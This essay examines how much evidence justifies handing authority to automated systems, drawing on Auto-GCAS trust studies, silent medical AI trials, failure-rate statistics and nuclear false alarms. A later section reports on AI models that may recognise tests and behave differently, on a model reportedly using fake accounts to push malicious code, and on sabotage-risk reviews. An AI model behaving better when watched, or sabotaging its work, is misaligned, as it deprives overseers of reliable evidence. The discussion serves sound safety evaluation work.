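*Understanding Is Key* points out that most research on trust in automation uses novices in laboratories, so the findings may not carry over to professionals who know a system well. Research on Auto-GCAS is one of the exceptions. Koltai, Ho and colleagues (in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*) and Lyons and colleagues report on questionnaires and interviews with the same 15 test pilots, who had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years.

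The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also cited its reliability in tests and its familiar recovery manoeuvre, which levels the wings and pulls up as pilots are trained to do. A pair of arrowheads on the display also influenced their trust. The arrowheads move towards each other as the aircraft nears the ground and meet when the recovery begins.

Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to mark their trust on the same kind of graph that the engineers used. Most of the 11 who did so began with too little trust. As they gained experience, they moved close to the diagonal, where trust matches capability, and ended slightly below it. The pilots judged the system's capability as well as their own trust, so the graph shows how closely their trust matched the capability they perceived. Only the flight tests could show whether that trust was warranted.

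When asked how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale, most pilots and 80% of the engineers chose level seven. At that level, the computer does the whole job and then reports its actions to the person.

Some of the pilots' trust had little to do with how well Auto-GCAS performed. Before flying with it, many trusted it more because they respected the engineers. Rumours reduced trust, including one that blamed the system for failing to prevent the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it installed. Several pilots thought it would help other pilots but that they were too good to need it themselves. Koltai and colleagues thought this belief might lead pilots to switch it off.

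These pilots had helped to develop the system, so they may have been unusually favourable to it. A later online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots found that trust depended on the pilots themselves, on what they had learned about the system and on the situation. Only about 12% had experienced an activation, so most were judging Auto-GCAS even though it had never taken control from them.

In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a planned four-year study. They judged that pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately, partly because it had already saved lives. They were surprised that an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation. This is encouraging because pilots who feared embarrassment would have a reason to turn the system off.

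Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware rather than on Auto-GCAS. They may often have been right, but this can keep trust high when the system has become less trustworthy, since a sensor fault can prevent it from avoiding a crash just as a software fault can.

### Lives saved and risks taken

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said Auto-GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s. The count may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's product page *Auto GCAS*, which has some text from about 2019, gives the same figures. An undated AFRL page gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

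Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, which is sometimes easy. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 15,800 feet to below 4,400 feet in seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, could not tell whether the student or Auto-GCAS had pulled up. The recording from the student's display later showed that Auto-GCAS had begun the recovery.

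A more difficult problem is that the system may change how pilots fly. Three of the 15 test pilots said it would, and one already felt more comfortable flying lower because of it. The display's arrowheads make such changes easier by showing how close the aircraft is to an automatic recovery. Most of the pilots who tested the system during development wanted the arrowheads off by default, while most of those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Ho and colleagues also found that the display could change how operational pilots fly.

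Riskier flying would have to be extreme to cancel the whole benefit. If a system prevents a share *e* of crashes, pilots would need to get into fatal situations more than

1 / (1 − *e*)

times as often before crashes rose above their old level. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of crashes like those in past records, for which the answer is 50 times. But new habits could lead to new kinds of crash. If the system prevented only half of those, doubling the risk would be enough. Riskier habits are also dangerous on any flight where the system is off or has failed without the pilot noticing.

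The number of saves can't settle the question. In 2016 the Air Force expected Auto-GCAS to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, and the count has already passed that. The system may be working better than expected, the estimate may have been too low, or pilots may be getting into danger more often. An earlier review of the programme had a similar problem. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a military doctor and pilot, found that the accident data used to judge Auto-GCAS could not be interpreted because it left out how many hours pilots had flown.

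A better test would compare how low pilots fly, and how often per flying hour they come close to an automatic recovery, before and after they get the system. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare pilots' altitudes with and without the arrowheads.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals have used silent trials to test AI that might later influence treatment. In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients, but their doctors don't see its predictions. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial.

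The researchers found that the patients' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. Without the silent trial, a model with an excellent test score might have given doctors advice no better than guesswork.

Silent trials can also expose errors in how developers chose their data. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on software for running models on live hospital records, describes a developer who excludes some past patients based on information that wasn't available at the time of the prediction. The model then looks good on old records, but in live use it also has to assess patients like those left out. A company would make the same mistake if it trained an automated network defender only on incidents its investigators eventually explained.

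*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) searched for such trials published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles it found. The vast majority reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against the patients' true condition, as established on site, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others. The articles also included less discussion of how staff would use the model.

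The missing checks matter because every accuracy score depends on some record of the right answer. If a hospital treats the diagnosis in its files as correct, a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes scores well, and one that catches an illness they missed is marked as raising a false alarm. Similarly, a company running a silent trial of a network defence system has to investigate some of the days without alarms, as well as the alarms, to count missed attacks.

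These trials have no formal guidelines. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, wants hospitals to be required to run the trials before adopting AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Evidence from one hospital may not be enough, because a tool that works there may fail in another.

### What a silent trial cannot show

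The main limitation of a silent trial is that people behave as though the system did not exist. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial that hid the AI's results from radiologists. This removed any risk of automation bias during the trial, but it also meant the trial could not measure how much automation bias there would be once radiologists saw the results.

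A silent trial can greatly underestimate how many attacks will be missed once staff start to rely on the software. Suppose staff miss 10% of attacks on their own, and the trial finds that the software misses 5%, for unrelated reasons. Together they should miss only 0.5%. But if staff come to rely on the software and miss half of all attacks, the combination misses 2.5%, which is five times as many as predicted, though still fewer than staff missed alone.

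In an experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of written cases. Members of the public who used the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used another source of their choice. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and trained staff would probably use them better. But the gap arose in the conversations between people and models, so testing the models alone would not have revealed it.

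A silent trial also can't show whether the system's actions would work, what else they would disrupt, or how an attacker would respond, since attackers have no reason to adapt to software that takes no action. *AI as an intervention* argues that medical AI should be judged by whether patients do better, ideally in a randomised trial. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

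Once a system acts, its accuracy also becomes harder to measure. If the software blocks remote access and no attack follows, it may have stopped an attack or responded to a false alarm. *DEPLOYR* suggests that it could help to compare cases just above and below the risk score at which the system acts. If that score is 80%, cases scoring 79% and 81% should be very similar except that the system acted only on the second. Comparing many such cases shows the action's effect without withholding it in a clear emergency. However, the method needs many alarms and measures the effect only in borderline cases.

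### Taking authority back

Operators' trust in a system can fall as well as rise. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 hours of test flights and argues that treating trust as fixed misses how it shifts as conditions vary. An organisation should therefore keep measuring how operators use a system after promoting it, for example by recording how often they switch it off and how carefully they check its actions.

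The decision to demote a system should depend mainly on its measured errors, because operators may keep trusting a system that has worsened. Some changes should also trigger demotion before any error occurs. A new image format helped make the kidney model no better than guessing, so an automated network defender should return to a silent trial, at least briefly, when its log format changes or its AI model is updated. The company can run the new version silently while the old one keeps its authority, if the old one still works under the new conditions.

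*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found many calls for rules on withdrawing models but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire them. Demoting a system requires people who can take the work back. A company that moves its software from acting alone to waiting for approval needs reviewers on duty that same night. If it disbanded the night shift after promoting the software, it may have to keep relying on a system it no longer trusts.

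## How much a record without failures proves

Suppose the power company's software has handled every real attack since the company installed it. Engineers call an occasion on which a real emergency requires a system to act a demand. If the software misses a fraction *m* of demands, independently each time, its chance of handling *n* in a row is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

Software that misses one attack in ten would still handle ten in a row 35% of the time, so a short clean record proves little. To put an upper bound on *m*, statisticians look for the miss rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely. For small *m*, the expression is close to e⁻ⁿᵐ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is

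*m* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a system handles *n* demands without a failure, the rule of three gives about 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. This means that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a record, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

The NRC's planning figure for automatic safety controls was one failure in 10,000 demands. Supporting that figure takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, or 15,000 years at two real emergencies a year.

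A single failure raises the number of cases required by more than half. The upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.74/*n*, the rate at which the chance of seeing at most one failure is 5%.

| Claim about missed emergencies | Demands needed with no failures | Demands needed with one failure | Years at two a year, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 20 | 60 | 95 | 30 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 150 |
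| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1,500 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 15,000 |

The weaker claims may be enough to justify delegation. If waiting for a person makes 5% of responses too late, the company mainly needs to know that the software misses fewer than 5%, which takes about 60 demands without a failure. The 1,670 automatic recoveries that Auto-GCAS made in testing support a much stronger claim, that it fails less than once in about 560 demands. That assumes the recoveries were independent, which they may not have been, since there were about 16 on each test flight.

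False activations are easier to measure because the software could produce one at any time. If a year passes without one, the upper bound on their rate is three a year, even if no real attack occurred.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, studied systems that run constantly, such as aircraft flight controls. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that met it would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a test would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

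Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either, because engineers would need to know how often the versions fail together. Suppose a system takes a majority vote among three versions. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two or more fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no shared failures. An engineer who then assumed the versions fail independently would expect the system to fail about once in 33 million hours, which is more than 300 times too optimistic.

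Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the case in terms of what an assessor should believe. Suppose the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After *n* clean demands, the chance that the next *k* are also clean is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *k* + 1).

When *k* equals *n*, this is about one half. A pressure trip that has worked in all 60 emergencies over 30 years therefore has only about an even chance of working in all of the next 60. To claim a higher chance, the assessor needs evidence from outside the record, such as knowledge of how the trip works.

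Engineers may have built a very reliable system and be unable to demonstrate its reliability, and neither paper shows that building one is impossible. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

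### Evidence from driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do that. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

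Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven almost as far as the first of those distances. The company reports more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It estimates that its taxis had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

The injury figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Chance could move a count of 185 by about 15% either way, so the true reduction is probably between 79% and 85%, if the human benchmark is right. This is strong evidence because injury crashes are common enough to compare statistically. Deaths are much rarer, and Waymo's headline figures combine them with serious injuries, so those figures don't complete the test that Kalra and Paddock described.

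TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that also favoured Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The study evidently counted a wider range of crashes than Waymo's injury figures include.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars built this record on urban roads Waymo had mapped beforehand. The record also came after the cars were already carrying passengers. Waymo calls it "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready. A power company can't copy the approach on its own, because a taxi fleet encounters hazards every day and the company may face two attacks a year.

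### Simulated emergencies

The company can create demands instead of waiting for them. If simulating an attack takes an hour, 100 copies of the software could work through 30,000 attacks in less than two weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can establish even extremely low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs. They calculate that a system at the one-in-a-billion standard with one input a month would fail after 16 days of testing on average, if each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that somebody also has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the test.

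Simulation requires realism, and the requirement is stricter than it looks. Let *u* be the share of real emergencies that the simulation doesn't represent. At worst, the software misses all of them, so after *n* clean simulated demands the bound on missed emergencies becomes

(1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*.

If the simulation leaves out one real emergency in 1,000, 30,000 runs without a failure support only the claim that the system fails in at most about 1 in 900 real emergencies. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the company would have to know that the simulation omits far fewer than 1 emergency in 10,000, which it can't learn by running the same simulation more times.

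The company can learn something by comparing the simulation with real incidents elsewhere, and by asking outsiders to design attacks its own staff have not considered. If the outsiders keep finding attacks missing from the simulation, *u* is still large.

### Starting from what is already known

Bayesian inference combines the record with a prior, which is what the assessor believed before seeing the record. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the software is good, missing 1 attack in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it is poor. The table shows how 60 demands without a failure change the 10% estimate.

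| If the software is poor, it misses | Chance it is poor, before the record | Chance it is poor, after 60 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attack in 10 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 1 attack in 100 | 10% | 5.8% |

The record almost rules out a glaring defect but hardly changes the odds of a moderate one. In the second row, the average chance of missing the next attack is still about 1 in 1,500. Most of the confidence came from the expert's starting belief, so someone who initially put the chance of poor software at 50% could reasonably reject the result.

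Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, deal with an expert who can state one belief but not a complete prior. If the expert has a doubt *x* that the failure rate is below *y*, the worst possible chance of failure on the next demand is

*x* + *y* − *xy*.

An expert who is 99% sure that software misses fewer than 1 attack in 100,000 can guarantee only that it misses no more than about 1 in 100, because there is a 1% chance that the expert is wrong and the software might then miss every attack. To guarantee 1 in 1,000, the expert would need to be at least 99.9% sure. Few experts could defend that figure for a new AI model, because nobody has a long record of similar models in similar emergencies to compare it with.

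### Pooling records from different sites

If 1,500 power companies ran the same software and each faced two attacks a year, they would face 30,000 attacks in total over ten years. Pooling their records assumes the sites are similar enough for one failure rate to describe them all.

A record pooled across sites can hide one where the software often fails. Suppose the software misses one attack in ten at a company with unusual equipment, and that company contributes only 20 of the 30,000 demands. The company has a 12% chance of seeing no failures in those 20, so the pooled record might contain none even though the company's risk is 1,000 times the bound.

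Driverless cars show why sites need separate results. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the independent study's favourable result. A city considering driverless taxis would want to know whether it resembles Austin or the other cities. Separating the results by city gives each one a more relevant record but less statistical evidence.

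An attacker who finds a way past the shared software at one site can try it at the other 1,499, so many sites may fail at about the same time, even after years without a failure.

### Simple parts and formal proofs

People trust a reactor's pressure trip for reasons beyond its record. A circuit that applies a 2-out-of-4 rule has only 16 possible combinations of votes, so an engineer can test all of them. For larger programs, a mathematical proof can sometimes cover every possible input without anyone having to test each one. The rule of three doesn't apply to either kind of evidence because neither relies on a sample.

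A proof that software is safe assumes a complete specification, meaning a precise statement of everything the system should and shouldn't do. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so engineers have to state exactly what they are claiming. A proof that MCAS's software matched its specification would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the specification allowed the system to push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

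Engineers can specify the limits in a mandate, such as blocking only remote access and doing so at most twice a day, even though nobody can write a complete specification for recognising an attack on a network. A small program outside the AI model could enforce those limits, and engineers could prove that it does. The program would limit the harm from a false activation, but the proof would not show that the model detects attacks.

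A simple second channel can also strengthen the case that a system will rarely miss an emergency. Suppose testing shows that an AI model misses 1 attack in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that a simple sensor has no faults within its specification. If either can trigger the action, the pair misses at most about 1 attack in 100,000, even if a faulty sensor would miss every attack the model misses. The calculation assumes that doubts about the model and the sensor are unrelated, and that the sensor's specification covers every attack. The second condition is hard to meet for cyberattacks and easier to meet for something like excess pressure.

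### New versions and new emergencies

The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same. If a developer replaces the model every six months and the company faces two attacks a year, each version handles about one. A ten-year record without failures could then consist of 20 versions with one success each.

An earlier version's record is still some evidence about a similar new version, but the chance that the update broke something limits how much that record can prove. If there is a 1% chance that the new version misses every attack, the chance of missing the next one is at least 1%, however long the earlier version's record is. The company can reduce this doubt by repeating its simulated attacks after every update. It can also keep an old version for longer, but it then goes without fixes and improvements.

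Emergencies also change. Thirty thousand demands without a failure put an upper bound on the average failure rate only for demands like those in the record. An attacker who finds one attack that works may keep repeating it, and a system that used to miss 1 attack in 10,000 could then miss nearly all of them.

Testing conditions may differ from real ones in less obvious ways. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, testers often give models only a fraction of the computing power they have in real use. An agent with more computing power might catch attacks it missed in the trial, or find harmful actions it didn't have time to consider then.

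Ordinary use avoids some of these problems but doesn't replace emergency trials. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It would have been less confident in its conclusions without several weeks of public use free of major incidents (METR, 2026). Those weeks are useful evidence about common tasks, but few users were asking the model to defend a power network under attack.

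### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pressure trip, an AI model might be able to distinguish a drill from an emergency. If it behaves differently when it detects a test, a clean test record puts an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests. Repeating the tests would make that figure more precise, but wouldn't show how often the model fails in real emergencies.

A model might be more careful when it thinks someone is assessing it, or it might treat a drill as unimportant and respond worse than it would in a real emergency. Either could happen without the model trying to deceive anyone.

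Testers can find it hard to tell whether a system behaved well because it recognised the test. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic agreed that newer Claude models had behaved better in tests than Claude Mythos 5, but disagreed about why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the improvement could reflect better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Only better training would give a company considering delegation reason to expect the same improvement in a real emergency.

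Reviews of what the model does in real use are less exposed to this problem than staged tests, but they accumulate evidence slowly because real emergencies are rare.

### A low risk that depends on limited capabilities

A model can also have a clean record because it isn't yet capable of doing much harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

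The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

A stronger model with the same intentions and safeguards could do more harm, so the finding may not apply to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibilities that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A year earlier, METR's reviewers had already relied on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

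Evaluators have to check for those limits again with each new model, and their tests are becoming too easy. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It had to use other evidence, including past trends and information from Anthropic, to judge that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

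By November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the risk is hard to bound with confidence even a few months ahead, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

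Delegation can weaken the argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited, even if the model stays the same. A model that couldn't break into a power company's control network could still shut the network down if the company gave it the authority and access. Before relying on a general finding of low risk, the company would need to test the model with those powers in a realistic copy of its network.

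## Nuclear launch and missile defence

No country has ever had to respond to a nuclear missile attack, so the systems built to do so have never been used in a real one. But they have produced false alarms, several of which governments have since documented publicly. In each of these, officers had minutes to judge the warning, and nobody could have recalled a missile launched by mistake.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

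On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a simulation that staff were using to test computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack showed nothing, and commanders cancelled the alert.

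Investigators never fully explained the failure. Congress's audit office, the GAO, said test data had accidentally entered the live system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger, wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The next year's false warnings are better understood. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes Strategic Air Command had ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. About ten minutes later, displays at the Pentagon's command post also began to show 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly landed. *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), a secret memo to President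 Carter, and *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, provide these details.

The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the missile counts. The chip turned some zeros into twos. NORAD added software to catch the error, then reproduced the error on 6 June while looking for its source. The new software missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

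Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why officers quickly concluded that the warnings were false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Some sensors fed the command posts directly, so the officers had a second channel that bypassed the faulty chip.

Hart and Goldwater credit "the human part" of the system with stopping the error. That is fair, but much of the officers' work was comparing two sources, which a simple 2-out-of-2 rule could also have done. People were more useful in noticing that the numbers made no sense, because nobody had programmed a computer to check for that. Afterwards, the Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the two sources, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

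Starting the engines was a mild action to gain time, which made it suitable for delegation. The senators called it prudent because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting an engine commits nobody to an attack. But a step that one side can easily reverse may still frighten the other. After the 1979 alert, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own. An unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The harm from a false activation therefore includes whatever the adversary does in response.

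The best-known story from this period has weaker support. In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates recounts that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when another call reported a false alarm. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better with a 3 a.m. call.

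### Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that checked such warnings, told his commander that this one was false. Petrov later told the Associated Press that he had been far from certain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

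He had two main reasons. Ground radars, which he trusted more than the new satellites, had not confirmed a launch. He also believed that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Neither reason was conclusive. The radars could detect missiles only well after launch, so the lack of confirmation in the first minutes meant little, and an attacker might have fired a few missiles at the Soviet leadership first.

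Forden and colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight reflected off high clouds when the sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana lined up near the autumn equinox. As more clouds reflected the light, the system reported more launches. The five reports looked like mounting evidence, but they were little stronger than a single report because they all came from one sensor affected by the same glare. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite in position to view the same fields from a very different angle.

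Whether Petrov prevented a war is disputed. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, said in the Associated Press article that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars before retaliating. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and people several levels above him would decide whether to launch. Still, nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

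These cases are encouraging but weak evidence of good human judgement. Officers correctly rejected the alarms of November 1979, 3 June 1980, 6 June 1980 and September 1983, but people who got half of such decisions wrong would still get four in a row right about 6% of the time. None of the alarms was a real attack, so they provide no evidence of how often officers would dismiss one. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to do so.

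### The chance that a warning is real

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million. A detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. When it sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%.

If two such detectors must agree, and their errors are independent, false alarms fall to one in 100 million days and the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 99%. But the pair misses about 2% of attacks, compared with 1% for a single detector.

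| Warning system | Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 days | 1% |
| Two that must agree, with independent errors | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million days | 99% |
| Two that must agree, sharing 1% of false alarms | 1 in a million | About 1 in a million days | 49% |
| One detector during a crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 days | 91% |

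If one false alarm in a hundred comes from a failure that affects both sensors, their agreement deserves only half the confidence it seems to. American designers tried to prevent such shared failures by using satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars that track the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds might fool the satellites but not the radars. However, the chip that failed in 1980 was in the equipment that transmitted NORAD's finished analysis, where it could corrupt the result regardless of what the sensors detected.

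False alarms were far more frequent than one in 10,000 days. Hart and Goldwater count four occasions in 1979 and 1980 when a warning was serious enough for a conference of senior commanders. The causes were a falling rocket body, the simulated attack, a Soviet training launch and the faulty chip. Such alarms occurred about once every five months. If the chance of attack was one in a million a day, each alarm had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being real.

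The last row of the table is the most worrying. In a crisis, an attack is more likely, so officers should take the same alarm more seriously. But the detector still gives just as many false alarms, and each is much more likely to persuade someone. September 1983 was a tense month, in which Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner.

### What is known about Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. It would operate under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

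Soviet leaders would activate the system only if they feared losing command of their forces. Once the machinery had confirmed that the launch conditions held, the officers in the bunker would launch the command rockets, and the machinery would relay the orders. The public record does not make clear how freely the officers could refuse. If they were instructed to launch whenever the conditions held, they would have exercised little judgement of their own.

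Because Perimeter waits for explosions, it is much less likely to activate falsely than a system that acts on a satellite warning. It may also have made hasty human decisions less likely, since leaders who are confident of retaliation after their own deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain alarm. However, a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure could satisfy some of the conditions for activation.

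The present state of Russia's Perimeter system is uncertain. The National Security Archive could trace its history only up to the early 1990s, but Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that it works and has been improved. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites his account in proposing an American system that would go further.

### The case for an automated American response

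Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argue that the United States has less and less time to respond to a nuclear attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and one launched from a submarine takes about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. Stealthy cruise missiles could destroy the command system before anyone noticed them. An enemy who thinks a surprise attack would prevent retaliation has less reason to hold back.

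Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by moving missiles by road and rail. It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent. Or it could place fast weapons near its rivals, in the hope of pushing them towards arms control. They find drawbacks in all three. For example, the first means accepting American deaths, and the third would be destabilising.

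Under their fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would detect the attack, select the matching response and order it. Unlike Perimeter, the system would itself assess the incoming threat. They concede that AI fails in many ways and that a nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition, so they think a narrow system is more feasible than a general one. They also say they care more about getting the United States to confront the shortage of time than about which remedy it chooses. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), they returned to the question of whether a president could make a timely and accurate decision.

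The argument for automatic retaliation is that it could prevent war. The expected-loss rule assumes that acting in time averts the harm, but missiles launched in reply do not stop the ones already in flight. An automatic response is therefore valuable mainly if it deters an attack that would otherwise have happened.

As a rough comparison, suppose a real attack and a mistaken launch would both lead to full nuclear war. Automation then reduces the risk only if it deters more attacks than it adds mistaken launches. With the figures in the table, one detector that could launch by itself would cause 100 mistaken wars for every attack it could deter. Two independent detectors would reduce the risk if they deterred just over 1% of attacks. If those two shared 1% of their false alarms, they would slightly increase the risk even if they deterred every attack.

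By the rule of three, showing that false launches occur less often than once in a million days would take more than 8,000 years without one.

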